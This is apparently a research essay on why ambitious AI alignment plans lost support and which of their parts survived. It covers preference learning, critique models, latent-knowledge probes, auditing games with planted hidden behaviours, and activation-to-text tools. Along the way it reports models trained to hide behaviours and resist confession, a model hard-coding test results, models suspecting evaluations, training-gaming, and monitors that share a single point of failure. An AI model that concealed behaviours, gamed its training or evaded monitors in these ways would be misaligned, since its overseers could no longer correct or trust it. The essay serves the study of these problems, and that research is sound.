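Commercial and structural reasons also overlap, because a company can use a partial safeguard immediately but gains nothing from an unfinished plan that needs every part. In 2023, Leech described the field's unofficial plan as combining a dozen methods that work on weaker systems and hoping for the best. He also noted that a misaligned system would have to get past every safeguard around it. Developers who rely on several safeguards therefore don't need all of them to work, while the system needs every part of its own plan to succeed.

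Finally, some ideas may have succeeded under other names. Leech calls RLHF and recursive reward modelling the "industrialised forms" of reward learning, the area that includes assistance games. We can check such a claim by asking whether the new method kept the feature that was supposed to make the old one safe.

RLHF did not keep the machine's uncertainty about its goal, which is a feature of assistance games. In their 2025 workshop paper *Scalably Solving Assistance Games*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to RLHF, which they say can reward deception. There is a better case that amplification succeeded under another name, since developers now use trusted models to help align newer ones, though not always with the amplified overseer that Christiano intended.

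### How much structure explains in each case

Structure explains amplification's loss of support better than it explains that of the other proposals. Amplification needed a way to inspect a model's reasoning. This was already Christiano's main concern in 2018, and it is much the same problem as ELK. The rest of amplification would not solve it, so he had a good reason to leave the larger plan and work on that problem instead.

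This explanation fits the timing, but it is partly a guess about Christiano's motives. Technology also mattered, because once a model could process a whole novel at once, researchers had less reason to split it into passages, whatever they thought of the overall plan.

Assistance games lost support mainly because people changed their expectations about how developers would build advanced AI. In 2022 Larsen put the chance that deep learning would scale to human-level general AI at about 95%, and Lifland put it above 80%. Both doubted that assistance games would help in that case.

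Some researchers who admired the framework declined to work on it for this reason. They said they would have been excited about it if advanced AI had seemed likely to come from explicit planning or search. So structure alone did not put them off, but it does explain why one mismatch with the technology was enough to do so. A correct theory of deference is little use as a complete solution if nobody can get a trained network to follow it.

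Debate has lost little support, so there is little loss to attribute to its structure. The structure did, however, influence how UK AISI and the founders of Resolution organised their research.

ARC dropped most of its 2021 approaches to ELK for a structural reason, because its rule was to reject any method with even one convincing counterexample. Researchers who extract knowledge from current models don't follow that rule, so they can use a method that usually works even if someone can imagine a case where it would fail.

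## Which parts kept their value without the plan?

The researchers who now extract knowledge from language models took up ARC's problem without adopting its plan. Other parts of the four proposals have found uses elsewhere too. Three questions help to separate them from parts that had a purpose only inside the plan:

- Can somebody specify the part without describing the rest of the plan?
- Can people check now whether it works?
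- Does anybody use it who has no belief in the plan?

A part that passes all three tests has kept its value without the plan. Outside use is the hardest test to pass, because outsiders need their own reason to adopt the part. Only a watchmaker has a use for one of Simon's subassemblies, even though anyone can check it. Outside use is also a biased test, since people adopt whatever improves their products, which may have nothing to do with safety.

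### Human preferences

RLHF rests on learning from human preferences. A person looks at two short clips of an agent's behaviour, or two answers to a question, and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score r so that

P(the person prefers clip 1) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

With scores of 2 and 1, for example, the predicted chance that the person will pick the first clip is 73%. Developers then train the agent to earn high scores from the reward model, which can rate far more clips than a person could. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour to make.

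Iterated amplification also needed a way to turn an overseer's judgments into training, with the amplified system as the overseer.

The preferences paper appeared 16 months before the amplification paper, but Christiano had been describing amplification in blog posts since 2016, so the publication dates don't show which idea came first. Other researchers had trained agents on human comparisons several years before either paper. Preference learning is therefore better described as an existing method that was borrowed and improved for the plan than as a product of the plan, and its success is weaker evidence that ambitious plans produce useful parts.

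Training on human preferences is clearly useful even to people who don't believe in amplification. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained partly this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large.

In an early failure from the 2017 project, a robot hand that should have grasped an object moved between the object and the camera instead, so it only looked to the human judges as if it had succeeded. ARC's vault example describes the same problem, where the camera shows a picture instead of the real scene. Amplification was one proposed solution, but the companies that adopted preference learning did so without it.

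### Critiques, steps and Elicit

Both debate and recursive reward modelling need a model that points out faults in another model's work. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries, and people who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws. In 2024 McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to criticise code. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its comments to those of human contractors 63% of the time, although it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Programmers now routinely ask models to review code, which is useful to them whether or not debate works as an alignment plan.

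Saunders and colleagues also compared a model's ability to tell good answers from bad ones with its ability to explain what was wrong. Even their large models seemed to recognise flaws that they didn't put into words. A programmer looking for bugs can tolerate that gap, but it is a bigger problem for a safety case built on debate, because the flaw that the critic leaves out may be the one that matters.

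Step supervision rewards a model for sound reasoning as well as for a good result, since a model may reach a good result by unacceptable means. It was Ought's main interest by 2022, and researchers at other labs tested it on mathematics problems. That year, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that rewarding only final answers to school word problems produced about as many correct answers as rewarding each step, with less labelling. But feedback on individual steps reduced the share of correct answers that rested on faulty reasoning to 3.4%, from 14.0% in the best earlier work. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used 800,000 human labels to train a model to score steps, then used it to choose among 1,860 attempts at each problem in a set of competition problems. It chose a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a model trained only on final answers.

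The case for step supervision has since weakened somewhat. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had tried scoring steps while developing its reasoning model R1 but gave up because steps are hard to define and judge, and the scores are easy to game. It rewarded correct final answers instead. Models may also be writing down a smaller share of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. An overseer who checks every step such a model writes may still miss most of its reasoning.

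Task decomposition kept its value in Ought's Elicit, which splits a literature review into finding papers, screening them against the user's criteria and extracting the same facts from each one. It shows passages from the paper so that the user can check those facts. Researchers use it because it saves time. But people already knew how to divide a literature review before Elicit, whereas Christiano needed a way to divide problems that nobody knows how to solve. He had found little encouragement in Ought's own experiments with film reviews.

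### The written reward as evidence

A year after the first assistance game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a related method called inverse reward design. Designers write a reward function with certain situations in mind, so a robot should treat what they wrote as evidence about what they want and remember where the evidence came from. The method assumes that

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

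where V is how good the resulting behaviour would be, judged by the true reward, in the designers' own training environment. β measures how skilled the designers are at choosing rewards.

In the main example, designers write a reward for a robot that crosses dirt and grass to reach a target, and the robot later encounters lava. There was no lava in training, so every value for lava fits the written reward equally well, and the robot stays as unsure about lava as it was at the start.

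That uncertainty doesn't make the robot careful. Suppose crossing the lava saves time worth 3 points, and the robot considers lava itself equally likely to be worth −50, 0 or +50. The average is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward drives across. To make it go round, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had it plan cautiously, giving more weight to the bad possibilities. A robot in an assistance game could ask somebody about the lava, but this one has only the written reward. A cautious robot will also avoid harmless new things, such as a carpet.

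People can specify inverse reward design and test it in small simulated worlds, but the full calculation takes too much computation for most real tasks, and the method has few users outside the research tradition that produced it. Similarly, AssistanceZero's successes so far are in Minecraft. A cruder form of reward uncertainty has spread further. Developers can train several reward models on the same preferences and lower an answer's score when the models disagree about it. In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues found that this reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it, because sometimes all the models make the same mistake.

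This kind of uncertainty helps protect training from a faulty score. But it doesn't give the trained system a reason to keep its off switch, which is what Russell wanted uncertainty to do.

### Probes and quirky models

The first well-known attempt at eliciting knowledge from language models came a year after ARC's report. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks for a model's beliefs without any labelled answers. The researchers give a language model the same question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". A probe, which is a very simple classifier, reads the model's internal activity and gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training adjusts the probe to minimise

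(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term of the loss is small when the two probabilities add up to one, and the right-hand term is small when the probe is confident. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, while a probe that always outputs 0.5 gets 0.25. The probe is trained without labels showing which answers are correct, so it can't learn people's mistakes from them. On average, it was 4 percentage points more accurate than the model's direct answers.

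*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) showed that a probe can reach zero loss by detecting any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a banana, instead of knowledge. The banana probe would give 1 and 0 to the two versions of every question with a banana, and 0 and 1 to the two versions of every other question. Its loss would be zero because its probabilities would always add up to one and it would always be confident. When the researchers added irrelevant words to the questions, the search often found those words instead of the answers.

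*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) offers a partial repair. The method groups similar examples and adjusts the activity within each group so that a conspicuous but irrelevant feature no longer stands out. This helps with the banana example, but it doesn't separate what a model knows from what it represents somebody else as believing, which is the distinction needed to rule out ARC's human simulator.

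Contrast-consistent search kept its value, since other researchers took it up, found its weakness and tried to fix it without depending on ARC's plan. It is less useful as a lie detector than it first seemed.

Tests like these need models whose hidden knowledge the researchers already know. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) supplied some. The researchers trained models to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appears in a question and to answer correctly when "Alice" does. They then trained probes on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. The best probe recovered 89% of the accuracy lost on Bob's questions, measured by how well it ranked true statements above false ones. It recovered only 75% when Bob's questions were also harder than its training questions. The test on harder questions is a small version of ELK's central difficulty, which is that people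 can train a reporter only on questions they understand.

Other researchers now use quirky models as test cases with known answers. *MechELK* (2026) tests its method on them, and *Split Personality Training* (2026), which trains a second persona inside a model to report what the first one conceals, cites them as earlier work. Quirky models are useful to anyone comparing ways of detecting hidden knowledge, whatever they think of ARC's worst-case standard. But a model that gives wrong answers when the name "Bob" appears conceals something much simpler than a system that has learned to deceive people on its own would.

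*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) extends the idea of consistency from single questions to whole sets of answers. A model labels a set of examples, and a program removes contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both marked correct. The program then splits the examples into groups, trains the model on all but one group, has it relabel the group left out, and repeats. The remaining labels are those the model can predict from one another.

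*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that this method and several related ones, including debate, have matched training on correct labels, but that the training pipeline as a whole is still semi-supervised. The method also works only for concepts that already stand out to the model. When the 2025 researchers invented a person who likes poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than chance at identifying that person's favourites. Consistent answers also needn't be true. A human simulator's answers would be predictable from one another too, because they would all describe the same observer's beliefs.

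### Auditing models with planted secrets

Later test models conceal things other than wrong answers. For *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. They recovered the word by clever prompting and by reading the model's internal activity.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models for *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. For each behaviour, they trained some models on conversations that display it and others on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder method or a stricter one that also penalises confessions.

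An auditing agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits for every combination of model and tool:

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that starts many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
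| A helper that has the model write the user's side of conversations | 53.2% |
| A helper that starts the model's answers for it | 51.6% |
| Summaries from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three helpers only prompt the model, so they need no access to its internals. Tools that do read or change internal activity raised the success rate on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but made little difference or did harm on the others. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stricter training against confessing, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

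The honesty tool is the closest of these to what ELK requires, and it performed worst. Models it was applied to often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, and the agent wasted its time on false leads. Another model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A tool for reading that model's internals correctly identified a feature about the format of programming-contest problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and never found the cheating. An overseer can therefore have true information about a model's internals and still not know what to ask.

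*AuditBench* doesn't cite ARC's 2021 report. It descends from auditing games, in which teams of people searched for a behaviour that colleagues had planted in a model. People outside ARC clearly work on the problem, though it is harder to say that ARC's plan led to that work. The report gave the problem a name and a memorable example, but several groups would probably have started looking for information that models conceal once models were capable of concealing it.

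### Turning activity into text

One recent method looks much more like the reporter that ARC wanted. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One copy receives an activation, the list of numbers that represents the original model's state at one point in a text, and describes it in words. The other sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Both receive training according to how close the reconstruction comes:

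score = 1 − (squared error of the reconstruction) / (squared error of always guessing the average activation)

The finished systems score between 0.6 and 0.8, so the text loses 20% to 40% of the variation in the activations.

Unlike ARC's reporter, the describer doesn't learn from human labels about what is true, so it can't copy mistakes from them. A description limited to what an observer would believe should also lose information and score worse. But the score doesn't require a description to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the text degenerated into gibberish while the score kept rising. The researchers prevented this by first training the describer on Claude's summaries of what a model reading the text might be thinking about. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

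Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker writing in English. This led the researchers to training data in which the questions had been translated into English but the answers had not.

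The researchers also looked for signs that the model suspected a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions mentioned this suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote it down. In ordinary coding sessions, the descriptions mentioned it in 2 of 50 transcripts (4%), both about designing evaluations. When the researchers rewrote test questions to look more realistic, the figure generally fell. These checks suggest that the descriptions track something real, but they don't show how strongly the model suspects a test. On a blackmail scenario, the method found less suspicion than the model had openly expressed.

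In an auditing game, the target was a model with a hidden habit of exploiting known faults in reward models. It had picked up the idea from documents about an invented Oxford study. Agents given the text descriptions could find this root cause without seeing the training data, which agents with earlier tools could not do reliably. Agents with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into separate features, did no better than agents without one. This was a single target, and it had learned from documents, as the easier models in *AuditBench* had, so the method may not do as well on the harder kind.

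Individual statements in the descriptions are often false. Given a passage about Korean history, the describer may name a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for themes and trusting a claim more when it recurs at several points in the text. The method also generates about 500 words or word-pieces of description for each activation, so they consider it infeasible to run on everything a model processes during training.

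Lindsey, who is on Anthropic's interpretability team, says the team used to aim at a full understanding of how neural networks work but has now shifted towards research that can help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Tools that turn a network's activity into text began as part of the same effort and became more important as the original goal receded. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on these tools, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

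### Parts with no life outside the plan

Ordinary distillation has kept its value. Companies regularly train small, cheap models to imitate large ones and measure success by how well the small model does the same tasks. Iterated amplification also needed distillation to preserve alignment, and for that version the answer to all three questions is no. It is defined in terms of the amplified overseer, so it can't be separated from the loop. Nobody can check whether a student model has kept its teacher's aims without a reliable way to measure aims. And a company that wants a cheaper model has no use for a step whose only purpose is to make the next round of amplification safe.

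Researchers can test one part of the question, whether a particular trait passes from a teacher model to a student model. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues gave a model a fondness for owls and had it write lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to favour owls too. This happened only when both had started as the same model. But the experiment also shows that a student can inherit traits that no overseer would notice in the training data.

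HCH, the imaginary organisation of people consulting copies of themselves, is easy to specify, but nobody can build it to see how well it works. ARC's penalty on reporters that rely on late steps in a calculation became useless when ARC found a counterexample, because it had no other purpose. ARC's newer estimators are an intermediate case. Outsiders can specify and test them, but so far they work best on random networks that nobody needs to understand.

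The parts that kept their value can be judged without the rest of the plan. A researcher can check whether a critic finds a bug, or whether a probe ranks Bob's answers correctly. But alignment-preserving distillation succeeds only if the whole loop does, so no result short of that could give an outsider a reason to adopt it.

### A comparison from outside the four proposals

Safeguarded AI is a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. According to ARIA, the original 2024 thesis was that the programme would show advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that can verify it. One strand, TA1, was to build the mathematical tools, and another, TA2, was to develop specialised AI systems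 that could use them.

In November 2025 ARIA stopped choosing teams for the second phase of TA2, shortly before applications closed. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than the programme's director, David Dalrymple, expected, so he thought they would soon have many of the abilities that the specialised systems were meant to supply. ARIA kept the mathematical tools and widened their scope from controlling physical machinery to verifying software, hardware and groups of AI agents. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a firewall, mathematically proven to work, for power grids and water systems that now communicate over the internet. By May 2026, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had made cybersecurity its main application.

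Here the plan clearly changed while one of its parts stayed. The reason differs from those in the four proposals, because ARIA dropped the specialised systems when it expected to get the same thing for free, and it says it still believes in the overall vision. The tools are easy to specify and unusually easy to check, since a small trusted program verifies each proof, and a proof covers all cases, while tests cover only a sample. Outside use is still mostly a hope. Dalrymple expects AI companies to train their models on the tools once ARIA releases them, but the test requires independent support, which ARIA can't provide because it still believes in the vision.

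### What the survivors lost

The parts that kept their value did so because people can check them now, on answers they can compare, bugs they can confirm and secrets they planted themselves. But the full proposals were meant for cases where people can't check, so success on these tests is only limited evidence that the parts would work there.

As an invented example, suppose a detector catches 90% of a model's lies and wrongly flags 5% of its honest answers, and one answer in 1,000 is a lie. In 100,000 answers, it flags 90 of the 100 lies and about 5,000 honest answers. This would help a team investigating an incident, since 90 lies are much easier to find among about 5,000 answers than among 100,000. But the detector misses 10 lies, so a plan that depends on catching every lie would still fail. Both rates also come from questions whose answers the testers knew. On questions that no person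 can answer, the detector might do as well, or it might miss every lie that was good enough to fool the people who trained it.

Developers never had the guarantee, so they didn't lose it, and a working critic is better than an amplified overseer that doesn't exist. But when the parts do well, it is easy to overlook that the guarantee is still missing. Preference learning made chatbots far more useful without making people better at judging answers beyond their understanding. Developers could see the improvement on ordinary questions every day, but had no comparable way to see how chatbots did on questions whose answers people couldn't judge.

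Combining several of the surviving parts narrows this gap less than their number suggests. Critics, probes and text descriptions work in different ways, so they should miss different things on familiar material. On unfamiliar material, they all depend on the assumption that a method that works where people can check will keep working where they can't. *AuditBench* gives a small example of what happens when conditions change. The most successful helper found 86.6% of the secrets in models that had learned them from documents and had the milder training against confessing. Its advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from conversations and had the stricter training. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which kind of model future systems will resemble, and recommend testing every tool on many kinds.

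## Is a full-solution proposal worth pursuing if it will probably fail?

The parts that survive a failed proposal work best where people can check the results, so somebody still has to work on the cases where people can't. An attempt to solve those cases completely will probably fail. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of full success, and Matolcsi left ARC believing its full plan had almost no chance. Both still see some value in having a plan.

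### What a plan can do before it works

Matolcsi compared ARC's work to building a bridge across the Atlantic. Some researchers were laying bricks in Liverpool by studying tiny neural networks, while others were laying the road in New York by planning how to use explanations that nobody yet knew how to find. He meant this as a criticism, but he could make it only because ARC had described both its early work and how the results would eventually be used. Someone who studies tiny networks without a larger plan faces the same gap but is less likely to notice it. UK AISI similarly turned the gaps in its safety case for debate into research questions for other people.

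A plan can also send researchers to problems where progress is hard to measure. In August 2026 Anthropic explained why it was testing automated alignment research on known failures such as deception and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). These failures already have public benchmarks, whereas progress on scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge is much harder to score. Work on the known failures is also safer to automate, because without a benchmark people have to rely on their own judgment and can miss an AI researcher's mistakes. These reasons are sensible, but they mean automation will probably speed up work on measurable problems first. The other problems may fall further behind unless somebody has a plan that needs them solved.

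Christiano gave another reason in *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an August 2019 interview with AI Impacts. If he tried the approach that seemed obvious to him and it didn't work, he expected to learn why it had failed and which parts of the problem were difficult. He also thought that clear evidence of difficulty would make people less likely to build dangerous systems. Developers who only suspect that trial and error might go wrong will probably carry on, but they might stop if they saw a strong argument that it can't work. A failed plan could provide that argument if it failed for a reason other people can understand.

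The interviewers asked what would happen to amplification if advanced AI did not resemble current systems. Christiano said his solution might then be "totally useless", or it might share subproblems with the solution people needed. He expected a lot of overlap, and thought that aligning expert systems, which follow rules people have written, would involve much of the same reasoning as aligning systems that learn. He also doubted that the final algorithm would look anything like the version of amplification he could write down at the time.

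So even in 2019, Christiano was defending work on the problems that amplification raised more than the design itself. Later developments partly support him, since amplification needed a way to inspect a model's reasoning, and that problem remained after interest in amplification faded. But once researchers know they need such a method, they can look for one without pursuing the rest of the plan.

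### What a 10% chance is worth

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

To check this, suppose that ARC is equally likely to succeed whether or not a takeover would otherwise happen. A 10% chance of success could then reduce the risk to 18% at best, if success removed all of the danger and nobody else would have managed it. Christiano claims about a fifth of that reduction. He says that success would cut the risk "by a lot" and that working now makes success significantly more likely, but he doesn't put a number on either. If success would cut the risk by 40%, and half of the chance of success depends on ARC working now, the reduction is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.02, which matches his figure. (He also includes some smaller benefits, so the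 main goal has to contribute slightly less.)

The estimate should also fit Christiano's description of ARC as a backup in case existing methods break down. Suppose half of the 20% risk comes from such a breakdown and half from developers applying workable methods badly. If ARC's success helped only with breakdowns, it would have to remove four-fifths of that half to cut the total risk by 40%. That is a lot to expect of a plan that still has no precise standard of good behaviour, though good explanations of neural networks would probably reduce the other half too. A commenter also pointed out that such explanations might help companies build capable AI more cheaply, and Christiano doesn't say whether he allowed for this.

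His arithmetic is therefore consistent, but it depends heavily on the 10% chance of success. If that chance were 1% and nothing else changed, the risk would fall only to 19.96%. Matolcsi says ARC's researchers usually gave the ambitious plan a 10–20% chance.

Matolcsi admits that his estimate of about zero might sound overconfident. But the stakes are so high that if he raised it just to seem modest, he would have to go back to ARC. He calls this "Pascal-mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger persuades you to hand over your wallet by promising an astronomically large reward. His objection is reasonable for tiny probabilities that people adopt out of politeness. It doesn't apply to Christiano, who believes his 10% estimate, and people reasonably accept 10% chances when the gain is large enough. In the worked example with five independent parts, the plan would match the value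 of its parts if its success were worth 400 instead of 100.

A useful tool might still reduce the risk as much as ARC would. Christiano himself says that developers have not pushed existing methods to their limits, and calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. He thinks it's fairly likely that those methods could in principle work for broadly superhuman AI, but that a takeover happens anyway because developers don't apply them well enough. If that scenario accounts for 10 percentage points of risk, a team that removed 4% of those points by improving monitoring would do as much good as ARC.

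Christiano thinks the large majority of alignment research should aim at scientific understanding, with "a bit of effort" going to the most promising new methods. He adds that if every safety project with resources similar to ARC's were as promising, some would succeed. If ten independent projects each had a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But the projects would need different premises, because ten versions of ARC's plan would all fail if neural networks turned out to be too hard to explain.

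A gamble also takes less work if failing projects stop early. Suppose a project takes five years and has a 10% chance of success, so one success takes 50 years of work on average. If 60% of failing projects found out after a year and stopped, one success would take about 28 years. Christiano hopes ARC will learn early whether its approach works. But ARC set itself a similar deadline in 2021, and later moved to a new approach to the same problem. Christiano told AI Impacts that a few failed attempts are weak evidence that a problem is really hard, because people often solve such problems after ten years of effort. That is true of many problems, but it makes it hard to tell when a project should stop.

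### Matolcsi on by-products

Dung and Mai question the search for a single, extremely dependable technique because they doubt that one technique can provide the very high level of safety that catastrophic risks require. They prefer defence in depth, and an ambitious project can still contribute to that if it produces something useful along the way.

Matolcsi thinks there is a decent chance that ARC's work will produce something useful even if the full plan is hopeless. He can imagine it leading to a technique like sparse autoencoders, which came out of a broader effort to understand neural networks.

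However, he doesn't think this is a good enough reason to do the research. He calls it suboptimal to work on a very unlikely plan in the hope of useful by-products, and he thinks the same of basic interpretability research done without a plan. He believes that ARC's researchers agree, and that they would choose other work if they were as pessimistic as he is. A team that wants a better lie detector will probably get one sooner by trying to build one. The exception would be a technique that nobody knows to look for until people find it while working on a larger project, but it is hard to predict which projects will lead to one.

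Matolcsi also insists that if ARC fails and produces only some interesting interpretability results, nobody should think less of it than of researchers who never had an ambitious plan. He thinks ARC deserves praise for making one, and that people should judge its results by the ordinary standards of interpretability research. This is compatible with his advice about what to work on, because a plan can be a poor reason to start a project without making the finished work worse.

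By that standard, ARC deserves credit for estimators that beat sampling on random networks.

### A goal in between

One of ARC's researchers, replying to Matolcsi in a comment, wanted to base the case for the work on developing a formal framework for heuristic arguments, rather than on the full plan or its by-products. The aim was to develop the framework well enough that people could convincingly apply it to neural networks. Such a framework would probably be useful for something, for the same reason that a complete understanding of a network's workings would be. Anomaly detection and low probability estimation would be ways to test and refine it, and ARC could replace them if they didn't work out.

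If part of a proposal is useful on its own, fewer things have to go right for the work to be worthwhile. Suppose ARC has a 20% chance of building the framework and, if it does, a 30% chance of completing the rest of the plan. The full plan then has a 6% chance of success, and there is a further 14% chance that ARC builds only the framework, which other people could use in their own plans. These numbers are invented, and the calculation applies only if the framework can be finished without the rest of the plan.

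Matolcsi doubted that it could. He agreed that such a framework would be exciting, but said it would still have to deal with empirical regularities, such as "Obama" following "Barack". ARC might avoid them by explaining a few networks one at a time, each trained on a simple algorithmic task. He wasn't very excited about that, and he suspected that even a method for a diverse range of such networks would run into a similar problem. He asked for an example of a goal that avoided the problem but still deserved the researcher's description.

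After discussing it with others, the researcher conceded that Matolcsi was basically right about any realistic use in alignment, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data. The only exception they had found was estimating the probability of a formally defined catastrophe on formally defined inputs, and they didn't find it compelling. Explaining even a formal event might require facts about the real data the model learned from, and restricting the inputs this way would also make the result less useful.

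The researcher kept the intermediate goal, because empirical regularities seemed no harder than the rest of the work and the questions about them would become more concrete once ARC had a theory of explanations. But the researcher now thought it worthwhile to work on both partly in parallel. In 2026 Christiano was still content to postpone most work on real data until ARC could explain networks in purely computational settings. That order makes sense if explanation is the harder problem, but if Matolcsi is right about where the difficulty lies, ARC could make years of progress before reaching the problem it is most likely to fail to solve.

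### Could the separable parts fail together?

Separable parts are supposed to survive each other's failures, but Christiano argues that many of today's methods might not.

Methods that adjust training all assume that a model's aims depend on details that developers can change without making the model much less useful. Very capable models might instead learn to do whatever training is most likely to reward, which Christiano calls training-gaming. If they do this however developers set up training, none of these methods will work.

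Methods that prevent harmful actions also assume that people can recognise malicious behaviour, at least when somebody points it out. Suppose one monitor checks a model's code and another checks its network traffic. Different teams can build and test them, but both send their warnings to the same human reviewers. If the reviewers can't tell sabotage from unusual engineering, neither warning will help. Christiano says that nobody knows when this will happen, but that all of these methods could plausibly fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

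Dung and Mai's analysis supports him. Under five of the seven conditions they considered, all three of the cheap methods they examined could fail: RLHF, a version of it in which an AI gives the feedback, and weak-to-strong generalisation. They therefore think that researchers should often prefer a method that fails under different conditions, even if it is less reliable. If existing safeguards all fail together 10% of the time, adding an independent method that works only one time in five lowers the chance of total failure to 8%.

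Dung and Mai also recommend keeping methods in reserve for when conditions change, which is similar to Christiano's case for ARC as a backup. He expects ARC's methods to work even if training always leads to training-gaming. But Dung and Mai didn't analyse ARC's plan, and it could fail for reasons specific to it.

Developers can also use their results to choose separable parts that complement each other. By their analysis, debate and representation engineering together cover every condition except bad generalisation from alignment training. Representation engineering finds and adjusts a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. It is still unclear whether developers can combine it with debate in practice.

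Developers can also improve separable parts by watching them fail. For example, when Claude answered English questions in Russian, Anthropic traced the fault to Claude's training data. Christiano told AI Impacts that safeguards can work better together than multiplying their separate chances would suggest, because strength in one area can make up for weakness in another.

But developers can learn only from failures they notice. If they penalise bad behaviour, they may get a model that still seeks reward and tries harder to avoid the penalty. A model with ambitious long-term goals could be even harder to catch. If it aimed for the widest possible deployment, it would try to look aligned in every evaluation, and training would reinforce that behaviour.

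Researchers may also have little time to learn. Christiano expects that even a very successful effort to delay dangerous AI would probably gain months or years rather than decades. Emergencies would take up much of people's attention, and AI assistants might still be poor at the conceptual research needed to find a new approach, so he wants researchers to do some of this thinking in advance.

He wouldn't bet on failures to inspire the new approach either. He compares a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, to get a reward with one that tries to take over the US government. He thinks the second needs only more intelligence, not a surprising new idea. If so, there is little reason to wait for larger failures before starting work. But this also supports his opponents' case, because developers can practise on small failures if they resemble the large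 ones, though they would still get no practice with a model good enough to hide its failures.

A commenter on Christiano's post doubted that developers had learned much so far, arguing that recent cybersecurity incidents had occurred at roughly similar rates across models even though developers had invested very different amounts in alignment. The commenter gave no figures, and Christiano was more optimistic than the commenter that adjusting training would help.

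### What would change their minds

Matolcsi said he would be "extremely impressed and surprised" if ARC found one method for explaining several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks. He would then have some hope that the method could extend to realistic models. If ARC explained networks trained on only one task, he would still be impressed, but he would want to see the details before changing his mind about the larger plan.

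ARC's public contest is an easier test because it uses random networks. AIcrowd, which organises the contest with ARC, describes methods for trained networks as "the ultimate goal, and remarkably hard". A winning entry would be a good sign for ARC's estimators but would not meet Matolcsi's standard.

Explaining the small networks in *AlgZoo* would be a closer test. Christiano has also described a harder one, involving the kind of network that chess programs use to score positions. ARC would first need to estimate how often White wins from a given position when both sides move at random, more accurately than by playing out a sample of games. It would then have to explain why the network's scores correlate with the results. He thinks this would be perhaps halfway to explaining a large language model. But he is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training does.

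Evidence about today's separable methods could also strengthen or weaken the case for a backup. In 2019 Christiano wanted to see whether AI systems would behave well just to gain people's trust, despite modest efforts to prevent it, and whether they would exploit things their overseers didn't know. By 2026 he thought recent evidence had made it look more likely that penalties teach models to avoid being penalised.

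The opposite evidence would be a change to training that takes few extra resources, stops models from gaming their training, and keeps working as they become more capable. Good behaviour alone couldn't establish this, so developers would need evidence from inside the model. ARC is looking for a way to provide that evidence.
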